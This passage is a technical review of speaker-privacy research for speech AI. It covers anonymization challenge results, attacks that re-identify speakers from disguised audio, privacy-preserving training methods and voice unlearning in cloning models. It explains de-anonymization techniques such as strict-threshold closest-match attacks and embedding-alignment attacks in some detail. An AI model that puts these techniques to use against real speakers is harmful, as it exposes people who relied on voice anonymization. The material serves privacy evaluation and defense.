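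The same team's T8-5 picks one of the two methods at random for each recording. Its EER of 41.3% put it among the six entries in the top privacy category. Its WER of 3.2% means about 1.4 more errors per hundred words than on unprotected speech, a small loss for most purposes. It preserved emotion much less well. Its UAR of 47.1% is 22 points above guessing, compared with 46 points above guessing on the original recordings, so about half of the recognizable emotion was lost.

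These averages don't show how T8-5 treats any one recording. Tomashenko and colleagues describe the mixing probability of 0.4 as the share of recordings that go through conversion, but the emotion scores fit only the reverse. If 40% of recordings go through transcription and 60% through conversion, the expected UAR is 0.4 × 30.6 + 0.6 × 56.7 = 46.2%, close to the measured 47.1%. The split as described would give 41.0%. So T8-5 apparently sends most recordings through conversion, which has an EER of only 6.9%. If Moen submits five recordings, the chance that all five go through transcription, which gives stronger protection, is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

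Some entries avoided much of the trade-off. T9 blends WavLM vectors from several random speakers into a new voice and adds features that capture emotion. It made fewer word errors than any other entry with an EER above 20% and had a UAR of 61.0%. T10-2's results look even better, but its team didn't follow the rule for anonymizing the recordings that train the attacker's verifier. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this can weaken the attacker and exaggerate the protection. T10-2 was one of two entries in the top category that broke the rules.

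Protection also differs between women and men. The attacker's EER on unprotected speech was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, so the 4.6% average describes neither group. With T17, a codec-based entry, the EER was 34% for women and 20% for men. With T33-2, a voice converter, it was 24% for women and 37% for men. A man who compared only the two systems' averages, 27% and 30%, would underestimate how much the choice affects his protection.

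The utility scores also have weaknesses. The speech recognizer and the emotion classifier were both trained on ordinary speech, so they may make errors on synthetic speech that a human listener would understand. Tomashenko and colleagues note that WER doesn't always reflect how intelligible people find anonymized speech. None of these scores penalizes a system for preserving words that reveal personal information, such as the speaker's name or workplace.

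### How identity gets back in

Several entries differ from each other, or from a reference system, in only one or two components, so comparing them shows which parts of the signal still identify the speaker after the voice has changed.

The recognizer's speech-sound features are probably one source of the remaining speaker information, since they describe how a sound was produced as well as which sound it was. B1 replaces the x-vector completely, yet its EER of 6.1% is close to that of unprotected speech, so the attacker must be using something else that B1 passes on. B5 and B6 reduce this leakage by vector quantization, which replaces each set of features with the nearest entry in a fixed list. B6, whose recognizer resembles B1's, raised the EER to 21.2%, but its WER was 9.1%. B5 uses a stronger recognizer and did better on both measures. The systems also choose substitute voices differently,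 so quantization may not account for the whole gain.

Pitch also carries information about the speaker. The entry T12-5 modifies B5 by smoothing the pitch curve, moving each value toward the average of its neighbours. This raised the EER from 34.3% to 42.8% and left the WER and UAR almost unchanged. T12-6 adds random noise to the smoothed curve, which should make the speaker harder to recognize, but its EER was only 33.1%. Part of the difference in EER may therefore reflect how well the attacker's verifier happened to train on each version.

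Timing and pitch also help identify a speaker. The telecommunications company Orange entered a system, T38-1, that predicts new timing and pitch to suit the substitute voice, and a variant, T38-2, that keeps the original timing and pitch. Keeping the originals made speakers easier to identify, lowering the EER from 28.5% to 15.2%. It also preserved more of the words and emotion, lowering the WER from 8.2% to 3.9% and raising the UAR from 32.2% to 37.0%.

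Tomashenko and colleagues report later attacks that identify speakers after anonymization, using timing and other cues unrelated to the sound of the voice. An attacker can measure how long each of a speaker's speech sounds lasts, either on average or in the context of the sounds around it, and train a verifier on those durations alone. Replacing the voice doesn't protect against this if the anonymizer copies the original timing.

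A transcript can preserve a speaker's pronunciation if it records speech sounds instead of spelled words. If Moen pronounces "wine" with a "v", a transcript of sounds can keep the "v", but ordinary spelling removes it. Reference system B3 works from a transcript of sounds, and also keeps the original length of each sound and a randomly altered version of the pitch. Its EER was 27.3%, well below the 49.5% of the entry that passes on only text.

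Vocabulary and character names may also link recordings, because each audiobook reader in the test read from particular books. In a later competition for attackers, one team trained its attack on text alone, though it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model.

### Stronger attackers

The verifier in the 2024 challenge had a fixed design, and the teams trained it with standard settings. The organizers then held a second competition to find out how much a better attacker would change the results. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 submissions from 11 teams against seven systems: the reference systems B3, B4 and B5, and the entries T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1. The attackers had the anonymized recordings, original and anonymized versions of the enrolment and training speech, a description of each system, and the software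 for the reference systems.

The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a 25–44% reduction from the original attacker's. Against six of the seven systems, the strongest attack started with a verifier pretrained on ordinary speech and adapted it to anonymized speech by training a small number of additional weights. The 2024 attacker was trained on 921 speakers, so the gain probably came largely from the wider range of voices used to pretrain the verifier. Other successful attacks used wav2vec 2.0 features, or converted all the anonymized speech to one voice to reduce the influence of the substitute voices.

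The organizers' accounts differ on how much protection was left. The 2025 report gives an EER above 25% for the best systems. The 2026 results paper puts all seven systems at 20% or above in one place, but the four strongest below 20% in another. The second claim appears to be a mistake, because those four started at 40% or more and lost at most 18 points, which leaves them at about 22% or higher. The stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the systems, so the 2024 results don't reliably show even which system protects best.

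T8-5 was the only one of the seven on which another team's attack worked best. That attack combined a verifier trained on a mixture of datasets with a scoring stage trained on anonymized speech. A simpler attack could identify which of the two methods produced each recording, then use the verifier suited to that method. Telling the methods apart seems feasible because only one of them keeps the original rhythm. If the attacker could do so, the expected error rate would be 0.6 × 6.9% + 0.4 × 49.5%, or about 24%, compared with the 41.3% that put T8-5 in the top category. This is an estimate from the published averages, not a test result, but it shows how much a standard attacker can miss by treating a mixture as one system.

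Attackers have also tried to undo the replacement of the speaker embedding in the x-vector pipeline. They collect embeddings from before and after anonymization and calculate the transformation, for example a rotation, that best aligns the two sets. They can then match an anonymized embedding with an original one (a linkability attack) or estimate the original from the anonymized one (an invertibility attack). Both attacks work best if the anonymizer shifts all voices in a similar way, because what the attacker learns from some speakers then applies to others. Drawing an unrelated substitute voice for each recording makes the transformation harder to estimate.

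### Searching for one speaker among many

An EER describes a yes-or-no decision about a pair of recordings. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous caller may instead want to search a collection of recordings of known people for a short list of candidates. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, tested five live-speech anonymizers against this kind of search at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using recordings of 223 American English speakers. For each disguised recording, the researchers ranked the original recordings by the similarity of their speaker embeddings and checked whether the right person appeared near the top.

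| System | Mean EER | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 34.6% | 12.3% | 45.1% |
| kNN-VC, the reference system | 35.0% | 3.0% | 24.8% |
| RASP | 35.7% | 3.0% | 24.9% |
| SHADOW | 43.9% | 0.9% | 11.4% |
| PHORTRESS | 48.6% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Shuffled speaker labels | – | 0.5% | 21.5% |

The first three systems have nearly the same EER, averaged over three verifiers and two substitute voices per speaker. But an attacker who trusts the top match would be right four times as often against VOXLET as against the other two. VOXLET adds random noise to a recording's wav2vec 2.0 vectors and rebuilds the speech from them. This apparently leaves some recordings very close to their originals.

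VOXLET's 45% hit rate is about twice the rate with shuffled labels, but that baseline is hard to interpret. The list contains recordings rather than people, since the first correct match with shuffled labels came at an average rank of 736 and there were only 223 speakers. Recordings of one person have similar embeddings, so the 50 nearest recordings probably come from fewer people than 50 random ones would. This would explain why SHADOW and PHORTRESS score below the baseline, and would also mean that VOXLET's 45% is further above chance than it looks.

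The attacker in this test is also weak. The researchers compared disguised speech with ordinary speech, using verifiers that had not been trained on any anonymizer's output. VoicePrivacy calls this an "ignorant" attacker. A near-50% EER for PHORTRESS is therefore weaker evidence that the speaker is hidden than a near-50% EER for T8-1, which was tested against a verifier trained on T8-1's output.

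A follow-up at NIST added the price in words and the traits that remain. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond EER*, used four sets of recordings, including native speakers of Spanish and Hindi talking in English. A classifier trained on ordinary speech guessed each speaker's sex and broad accent group, and the table gives its AUC, with 0.5 as chance:

| System | EER | Sex (AUC) | Accent (AUC) | WER |
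|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 27.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 24% |
| RASP | 38.9% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 44% |
| SHADOW | 45.4% | 0.96 | 0.71 | 37% |
| PHORTRESS | 49.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 70% |

On unprotected speech, the classifier had an AUC of 0.97 for sex and 0.86 for accent. SHADOW therefore hid speakers' identities quite well from this attacker but left their sex almost as easy to detect as before. PHORTRESS hid everything the researchers measured, but a speech recognizer had a word error rate (WER) of 70% on its output, so someone who needs to be understood could hardly use it. The WER was highest for non-native speakers, at 82% for the Spanish group and 75% for the Hindi group, compared with 57–62% for native English speakers.

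The follow-up measured how closely disguised embeddings match the originals after the best possible rotation, a regularity that attacks on x-vector systems exploit. With one verifier, the average cosine similarity after alignment was 0.41 for PHORTRESS and between 0.56 and 0.62 for the other four systems, compared with 0.31 for random pairings. Much of the original arrangement of voices evidently remains in systems whose EER is above 38%.

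A live conversation also needs a disguise that stays the same between sentences, because the other participants need to know who is talking. The 2026 study measured this by testing how well verifiers matched different clips in the same invented voice, so a low EER is good here. SHADOW's was 5.5% and PHORTRESS's was 24.6%, which suggests that a PHORTRESS user can seem to change voices during a call. The VoicePrivacy rules avoid this requirement by treating every recording separately. A stable disguise also lets an eavesdropper collect everything one user says and look for further clues to their identity.

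### Two attackers with the same EER

The attacker's choice of threshold matters even more than the choice between pairs and lists. At an EER of 35%, an attacker using the EER threshold would wrongly match 35% of strangers. Exposing a particular person requires a much stricter threshold, as does accusing a company of training on someone's voice. The attacker will then miss most of the target's recordings, but can act on the few that match.

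In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) argue that privacy tests should therefore measure how many recordings an attacker can identify with almost no false matches. They anonymized real speech with B5 and trained a verifier on anonymized recordings from a different collection. The attacker had 30 known recordings of the target, passed through the same anonymizer. The attacker could either average their embeddings and compare a new clip with the average, or compare the clip with each known recording and keep the highest similarity.

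The two attackers had nearly the same EER, at 36.3% for averaging and 35.1% for the closest match. To see the difference at a strict threshold, suppose that Moen has posted 100 anonymized clips to a forum that also holds 10,000 clips by strangers. With the measured rates, each attacker could expect these results:

| Threshold | Result | Averaging | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER threshold | Moen's clips found | 64 | 65 |
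| EER threshold | Strangers' clips wrongly flagged | 3,630 | 3,509 |
| 0.01% false matches | Moen's clips found | 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.01% false matches | Strangers' clips wrongly flagged | 1 | 1 |

At the EER threshold, both attackers get about two thirds of Moen's clips mixed with thousands of strangers' clips, so they learn little. At the strict threshold, the averaging attacker will probably find none of her clips. The closest-match attacker gets about 20 clips, about 19 of them hers.

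Tsaprazlis and colleagues summarize this advantage in a single number, borrowed from differential privacy. If TPR is the share of the target's clips that the attacker finds and FPR is the share of strangers' clips wrongly flagged, the loss of privacy is at least

ε = max{ ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

At the strict threshold, the first term determines the result. It is ln(0.1883 / 0.0001), or about 7.5, for the closest-match attacker and ln(0.0018 / 0.0001), or about 2.9, for the averaging attacker. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is Moen's. On the forum, those odds start at 1 to 100. A flag from the closest-match attacker multiplies them by 1,883, to about 19 to 1, and a flag from the averaging attacker multiplies them by 18, to about 1 to 5.6.

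The gap between the two attackers grows with the number of known recordings. With one recording, the two methods are identical and found 1.1% of the target's clips at the strict threshold. With 200, the closest-match attacker found 52.8% and the averaging attacker found 0.3%. A public figure, or a narrator like Moen with hours of audiobooks, therefore faces a much greater risk than someone with a single voicemail in circulation.

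Tsaprazlis and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons, half of them between different speakers, so a false-match rate of 0.01% corresponds to only five false matches. A few more or fewer would shift the threshold. They also anonymized every recording four times with different substitute voices. If some comparisons paired two versions of the same original recording, the closest-match attacker would have benefited from shared words and timing, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The test covers only one anonymizer, and another might not show the same gap.

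Even so, the result weakens the evidence from the 2024 challenge, whose attacker averages the embeddings of about 15 known recordings per speaker. B5's EER of 34.3% there was measured against the kind of attacker that found almost nothing at a strict threshold. The stronger kind is closer to the test in the EDPB's draft guidelines, under which success against one person is enough.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues found the same sensitivity to method when they tried to recover gender and accent from B5's output. Comparing trait embeddings by cosine similarity did no better than chance, but a simple classifier trained on pairs of anonymized recordings separated both traits almost perfectly. The cosine result therefore did not show that the traits were hidden. The low AUCs for PHORTRESS in the NIST study also come from a classifier that was never trained on anonymized speech, and they could rise with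 such training. In the B5 experiment, however, the researchers chose substitute voices by gender and accent. If a substitute often shared the speaker's traits, the classifier may have been detecting the substitute's traits rather than any left over from the speaker.

For the 2026 VoicePrivacy competition, Miao and colleagues respond to the stronger attacks by pretraining the attacker's verifier on converted speech and adding comparisons between men and women. They add these comparisons because an attacker doesn't know whether the anonymizer has kept the speaker's gender. If a system always keeps it, the comparisons are easy to reject, which should lower the system's EER. A new track requires one system to handle English, French, Spanish and German. The privacy categories still depend on EER alone, with the same minimums of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so two systems could share a category even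 if a careful attacker would find half of Moen's clips after one system anonymized them and none after the other did.

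## Designing and training models to carry less speaker identity

Developers can also limit what a model stores about speakers during design and training, either by restricting what reaches the language model or by changing how training adjusts the weights. The most drastic option is to give the language model no voice information at all.

### Giving the language model only a transcript

The cascaded design limits how much speaker identity reaches the language model by passing it only a transcript. He and colleagues argue for using this design wherever it is adequate, based on the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the access its task requires. For example, a PDF reader should have no access to the microphone, and an assistant that only carries out spoken commands doesn't need the sound of the user's voice.

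A transcript loses intonation, emphasis, pauses, laughter and background noise. A plain transcript also omits who said what and whether people spoke at once. How much this matters depends on the product. A pronunciation tutor can't work from text, though He and colleagues propose giving it only the acoustic features relevant to pronunciation. A recognizer can restore some of the lost information as text, for example by labelling each line with a speaker number. In the VoxPrivacy tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept secrets more reliably when given labelled text than when given audio.

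He and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically measured how much direct access to sound improves common uses. They trace the end-to-end design to models that process images, where a written description loses too much detail. Transcribing a spoken command loses far less.

They also answer two objections. The first is that training a model to refuse improper requests would be simpler. They reply that such training is too easy to get around, as their naming test on GPT-4o showed. Even a model that always refused would have the voice in its hidden states, where a probe could find it. The second objection is that models that process images raise the same risks. They reply that developers can separate identity from speech more easily than from images, by transcribing the words or by altering pitch and formants, and that people can switch off a camera more easily than they can avoid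 speaking. Altering formants is the weak part of this reply, because the resonances that identify a speaker also distinguish vowels. A transcript avoids the problem because it contains no sound.

The recognizer still processes the voice and may retain information about the speakers in its training data. Running it on the user's device would keep the user's voice off the company's servers, but would not remove that information.

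### Putting an anonymizer in front of the model or inside it

Some products need the sound of the user's speech. A full-duplex dialogue model, for example, processes it continuously, even while talking, so that users can interrupt. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much speaker identity two such models carry in their hidden states and how much of it an anonymizer removes. One was Moshi, which receives speech as tokens from a neural codec. The other was their own reimplementation of SALM-Duplex, which receives vectors from an encoder that began as part of a speech recognizer. They also built a version of SALM-Duplex that takes tokens.

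They ran the 2024 VoicePrivacy recordings through each model and trained a speaker verifier on the hidden states. The attacker was lazy-informed, with no verifier adapted to disguised speech. In one defense, a streaming anonymizer disguises the sound before the model's own encoder receives it. In the other, the anonymizer's encoder replaces the model's and passes disguised tokens straight to the language model. This skips the step of turning them back into sound, but the developer has to retrain the model. The table gives the attacker's equal error rate (EER):

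| Model and input | Defense | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, tokens | None | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Moshi, tokens | Disguised sound | 42.5% | 37.6% | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| SALM-Duplex, vectors | None | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| SALM-Duplex, vectors | Disguised sound | 31.5% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| SALM-Duplex, tokens | None | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% | 11.2% |
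| SALM-Duplex, tokens | Disguised tokens | 43.8% | 40.5% | 40.1% | 41.0% |

Without a defense, Moshi leaks speaker identity about equally at every layer, while SALM-Duplex leaks less in its later layers. The recognizer-based encoder already reveals much less about the speaker than the token encoders, which were trained to reconstruct the original audio.

Longer conversations make it easier for an attacker to link recordings of the same person. Kuzmin and colleagues measured this with linkability, a score from 0 to 1. Without a defense, linkability rose sharply within the first few turns. With a defense, it rose over ten turns from 0.10 to 0.22 in SALM-Duplex with disguised tokens and from 0.17 to 0.33 in Moshi.

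To measure the cost, they scored how close each answer came in meaning to a reference answer (1 is a perfect match), how often the model took its turn correctly, and how long the user waited for a response:

| Model and defense | Written answers | Spoken answers | Successful turn-taking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, disguised sound | 0.50 → 0.39 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 85% → 72% | 0.50 → 0.72 s |
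| SALM-Duplex, disguised sound | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 97% → 94% | 0.68 → 0.80 s |
| SALM-Duplex, disguised tokens | 0.45 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 85% → 68% | 0.44 → 0.50 s |

The biggest EER gain for SALM-Duplex, from 11.2% to 41.0%, is measured against a version that Kuzmin and colleagues had made leakier by switching it to tokens. Compared with the original model, the EER rises from 28.5% to 41.0%, and the score for spoken answers falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Disguising the sound lowers that score much less but adds only 6 points of EER. In the VoicePrivacy attacker competition, better attackers cut the EERs of anonymizers by more than that, so the 6-point gain may mean little. Kuzmin and colleagues regard the leakage they measured as a lower bound.

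The anonymizer also uses most of the computing time. On one GPU, the original SALM-Duplex processed speech 263 times faster than real time, but only 1.7 times faster than real time with the anonymizer in front. That is fast enough for a live conversation but would make serving many users much more expensive.

Developers could also disguise the voices in training recordings. He et al. suggest this to stop a model from learning which voice belongs to which name, and compare it to blurring faces in photographs before a model receives them. But disguising voices can remove useful information. Yan, Simons and Urovi (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*, trained a classifier to detect flare-ups of lung disease from patients' speech. When they first converted every recording to the same voice, its AUC on new patients fell from 0.62 to 0.44, no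 better than guessing. They conclude that the classifier had been relying on speakers' identities, but the conversion may equally have erased signs of illness.

### Training against a speaker classifier

In adversarial training, the developer attaches a speaker classifier to the encoder and trains the two against each other. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, train an emotion recognizer this way by alternating between two steps. They first freeze the encoder and train the classifier to identify the speaker from the encoder's output. Then they freeze the classifier and adjust the encoder to make emotions easier to recognize and speakers harder to identify.

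A common shortcut does both at once with a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes the encoder's output to the classifier unchanged, but during training it multiplies the correction that flows back to the encoder by −λ. The classifier improves while the encoder moves in the direction that makes the classifier worse. In effect, the encoder minimizes

L = L_task − λ · L_speaker

where L_task is the error on the useful task, L_speaker is the classifier's error and λ sets how much hiding the speaker counts.

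Choi and colleagues object that gradient reversal rewards the encoder for any mistake the classifier makes. For example, the encoder could make Moen's clips resemble Allen's and Allen's resemble Moen's. The classifier would then always misidentify the two, but a new classifier would quickly learn the swap. Choi and colleagues therefore train the encoder to maximize the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier gives each of their eight training speakers the same probability, 12.5%.

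Without adversarial training, the emotion recognizer averaged 56.5% accuracy on actors it had not been trained on. It averaged 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with maximum entropy. In a smaller test, replacing a simple speaker classifier with a strong speaker verification network raised accuracy from 56.2% to 62.7%. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that training against a weak classifier leaves speaker identity in the model. But they did not measure how much identity remained, and accuracy on new speakers can improve for other reasons.

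Yan and colleagues compared the same lung-disease model with and without gradient reversal. On new patients, a verifier that compared the model's embeddings correctly judged whether two recordings came from the same person 69% of the time without reversal and 55% with it. The model detected flare-ups equally well in both cases, with an AUC of 0.60. In a second task, telling asthma from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.73 with reversal, but the verifier's accuracy hardly changed, going from 75% to 73%.

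The test compared every pair of recordings from only five patients. If each patient contributed equally, about 80% of the pairs came from different people, so a verifier that labeled every pair "different" would be right about 80% of the time, not the 50% they treat as chance. An accuracy of 55% could therefore reflect a badly placed threshold. Their other measure, of how far apart the patients' recordings lie, fell only from 0.87 to 0.69.

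The classifier used in training can't be used to test whether identity has been removed either. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026), which covers models that predict a listener's short responses, such as "mm-hm", reports that the classifier can fall to chance while the representation still contains recoverable identity. The remedy is to freeze the encoder and train a new probe. For 21Codec, this test showed that the training penalty had removed only part of the identity. Identity may be especially likely to survive where it overlaps with the melody and rhythm of speech, so the system in *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) also adds noise to the dimensions that reveal most about the speaker.

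*Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, describes the largest test. The researchers built a codec for training language models, with one stream of tokens for words and tone and others for the voice. They applied gradient reversal to the first stream, using a classifier trained on more than 1,000 speakers. Reversal alone badly damaged the content, because the easiest way to defeat a speaker classifier is to destroy information, so they also trained the stream to match the output of a middle layer of HuBERT.

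They then rebuilt speech from the first stream alone and ranked 7,974 people by how similar their rebuilt clips were to one from the target speaker. Averaged over 100 trials, the target speaker's rank was about 1 for ordinary recordings, compared with 3,988 expected by chance. After adversarial training, the rank was 495 for the median speaker and 35 or lower for the most exposed 1%. SpeechTokenizer, a codec trained without a speaker classifier, hid speakers much better, with a median rank of 1,930. However, its rebuilt speech was almost expressionless, so it evidently removed tone along with speaker identity.

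Tura-Vecino and colleagues warn that gradient reversal is not guaranteed to remove speaker identity for people outside the classifier's training set, and nearly everyone who uses the codec will be outside it.

### Limiting what one speaker contributes

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, though only about training data. It treats two training sets as neighbours if one is the other plus all the recordings of a single speaker. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, use the standard definition. A randomized training procedure M satisfies it if, for any neighbouring sets D and D′ and any set R of possible trained models,

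Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit set by ε.

Suppose an investigator is 50% sure that a company trained on Moen's recordings, and then examines the model. Ignoring δ, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the investigator can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 4.5 the limit is 98.9%, and with ε = 7.2 it is 99.9%. These are worst cases, and a real attack may achieve much less.

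To get the guarantee, the developer computes the change in weights that each speaker's recordings would cause, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes over many speakers, and adds random noise. Pelikan and colleagues, most of them at Apple, used this method on a speech recognizer with about 250 million weights. They first trained it on 100 hours of audiobooks, then on recordings by 34,753 volunteers for about 2,000 rounds, with 1,024 volunteers in each round.

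| Noise | Word error rate | ε in the actual run | ε if far more people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | No limit | No limit |
| Lower | 20.4% | 120 million | 7.2, with 70 million people |
| Higher | 23.7% | 11 million | 4.5, with 7 million people |

The word error rates come from the actual run, but the single-digit privacy budgets are extrapolations that assume the recognizer would be just as accurate with about 200,000 speakers per round. With more people in each average, each person contributes less, so the same noise hides that contribution better. A budget of 11 million provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. A phone maker might recruit 7 million speakers, but most developers of synthetic voices could not.

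*Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, López and Sant, 2026) extended the method to models that join a speech encoder to a language model, using speech from 316 audiobook readers. In a model built from Whisper and a small language model, noise raised the word error rate from 18.4% to 19.6%. A variant with a separate limit for the encoder reached 19.9%. Luque and colleagues calculate that this variant gives the encoder, which handles the voice, 4.5 times stronger noise relative to its limit. They report no value of ε and ran no attack. Their noise was only a tenth as large as the limit on one speaker's contribution, so by a rough calculation ε would be in the hundreds after 40 rounds.

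Some papers protect single recordings instead of speakers, which is much weaker for someone with many clips. If the guarantee for one clip is ε = 0.5, the guarantee for all 400 clips by one narrator can be as weak as ε = 200. Strong protection is hard to achieve even for single recordings. In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20,000 clips to label speakers as male, female or other. At ε = 0.12, it gave every clip the same label.

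None of these three teams trained a model with a small privacy budget per speaker and then attacked it. The closest evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, whose membership tests on privately fine-tuned voice cloners performed near chance.

Another approach adds noise to recordings before anyone shares them. Local differential privacy applies its guarantee to every pair of possible inputs, so the released speech would be almost equally likely whichever speaker it came from. In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with a zero-shot synthesizer that reads a transcript aloud in the voice described by a speaker embedding.

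Adding noise to the speaker's own embedding worked badly. The equal error rate (EER) reached its maximum only when ε fell to about 2,600, which is still too large for the formal privacy guarantee to be meaningful. The researchers suspect that the synthesizer was failing by then. Near that point, an attacker who compared recordings of the same sentence could still identify 20–30% of matching pairs at a false-match rate of 1%.

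The other method replaces the embedding with one from a public pool of 527 donors. It draws donor *j* with probability proportional to exp(ε·s_j / 4), where ε is the privacy budget and s_j is the cosine similarity between the donor's embedding and the speaker's. At budgets up to about 100, the choice was close to random and the EER stayed at chance. A budget of 100 provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, but speech quality and word error rate barely changed across the range, so a developer could choose a budget near 1 with little effect on either. The method does not protect the transcript, and the attackers used a verifier trained only on ordinary speech.

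Tura-Vecino and colleagues added similar noise to their codec's first stream during training, which raised the median rank from 495 to 1,029. They switch the noise off when the codec is in use, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the tokens it produces. Rebuilt speech had a word error rate of 9.1%, compared with 5.3% for the original recordings.

### Voices supplied after training

The methods affect the four abilities differently:

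| Method | Encoding voices | Remembering training speakers | Naming a speaker | Imitating from a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Removed from the language model | The recognizer may still remember | Possible only from the words | The language model has no voice to copy |
| Anonymizer | Reduced as far as the disguise works | Reduced if the training speech is disguised too | Reduced in the same way | The model copies the substitute voice |
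| Adversarial training | Reduced in the layer it targets | Not tested directly | Reduced if naming depends on that layer | Still possible if the voice arrives by another route |
| Speaker-level differential privacy | No limit | Limited by ε | Limited for links learned from her own recordings | No limit |

Differential privacy, like exact retraining, does not prevent a model from imitating Moen's voice. It only limits how much a model trained with her recordings can differ from one trained without them. A zero-shot system trained without them can already copy her voice from a sample, and one trained with them under a very small ε behaves almost identically, so it can copy her too. The guarantee covers only the training set, and her sample is supplied after training.

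The limit on memorization also depends on how the developer counts speakers. If Moen's recordings are stored under three account names, the procedure treats her as three people, and she can influence the model about three times as much as intended. If someone else uploaded an interview with her, it counts toward the uploader's contribution, even though it may be the recording that links her voice to her name.

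A model designed to carry less speaker identity can still clone voices. Tura-Vecino and colleagues trained a speech synthesizer on their codec's tokens, with the speaker's voice as a separate input. The synthesizer could reproduce the words and tone of one person's recording in another person's voice, although they had not trained it for voice conversion.

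## Removing a speaker from the weights of a voice-cloning model

Retraining a voice-cloning model from scratch without a speaker's recordings is the most thorough way to remove them, but it hardly affects how well the model copies that speaker. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* with VoiceBox, a zero-shot text-to-speech system designed at Meta. They trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by some 7,000 people, then retrained it from scratch without ten readers picked at random. Given a three-second sample of each voice, the original model copied the ten readers with an average speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.708, and the retrained model scored 0.687.

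With the same extractor, real clips of the same person had an average SIM of 0.66, and clips of two different people averaged 0.09. The retrained model's copies resembled each sample about as closely as a person's own recordings resemble one another. The drop of 0.021 is a rough measure of how much memorizing the ten had helped the model. Some of the drop may be chance, since SIM on other voices also fell slightly, from 0.649 to 0.643. Continuing to train the original model on everyone except the ten gave a similar result (0.675). *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) did the same with the public model F5-TTS, and SIM went from 0.657 to 0.656.

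*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that researchers often treat as one: removing the influence of particular training data, and suppressing particular outputs. Reaching one does not guarantee the other. The paper describes an image generator that could still draw Mickey Mouse after its developers excluded copyrighted pictures of him from the training data, because some personal photographs in the data showed him. To stop a voice cloner from imitating Moen, a developer has to remove, for her voice only, an ability that the model learned from thousands of other people.

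### Training the model to answer with another voice

VoiceBox learns to reconstruct a hidden part of a recording from the surrounding sound and a transcript that gives the speech sound at each moment. To clone a voice, a user supplies a short clip and some new text. The model treats the audio for the new text as a missing part of the recording and generates it in the same voice.

The network fills a gap by starting from random noise and changing it step by step into speech. At each step it predicts the direction in which the sound should change. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over clips and steps:

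L = ‖m ⊙ (u − v)‖²

Here *u* is the direction that leads to the target recording, *v* is the network's prediction, and *m* restricts the comparison to the hidden part.

Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), the main method Kim and colleagues propose, keeps this loss but changes the target. For each clip of Moen, they first give the original model, the teacher, only the transcript. Without a voice sample, VoiceBox generates the sentence in a voice that depends on its starting noise. They then give the model they are modifying the same transcript and part of Moen's clip, and train it to produce the teacher's version. Both versions follow the same timing, so the loss can compare them moment by moment. The teacher starts from different noise each time a clip of Moen comes up, so the target voice varies.

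The variety matters because a fixed change could be reversible. If the model always answered Moen's sample by raising the pitch of her voice, someone could lower it again. For retained speakers, Kim and colleagues use the ordinary loss, with the person's own recording as the target. The total is

L_total = λ · L_retain + (1 − λ) · L_forget, with λ = 0.2

The forget loss therefore has four times the weight of the retain loss. But only about a fifth of the training clips came from forget speakers, so if the loss is summed over clips, the two terms have about equal influence on training.

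Because the model now has to distinguish Moen's voice from others, anyone with a clip of her could give it to the model, see that it fails to copy her voice, and infer that she had asked for removal. TGU also trains on her recordings, so a company that had retrained from scratch without them would have to use them again to suppress her voice.

### Methods that push the model away from a voice

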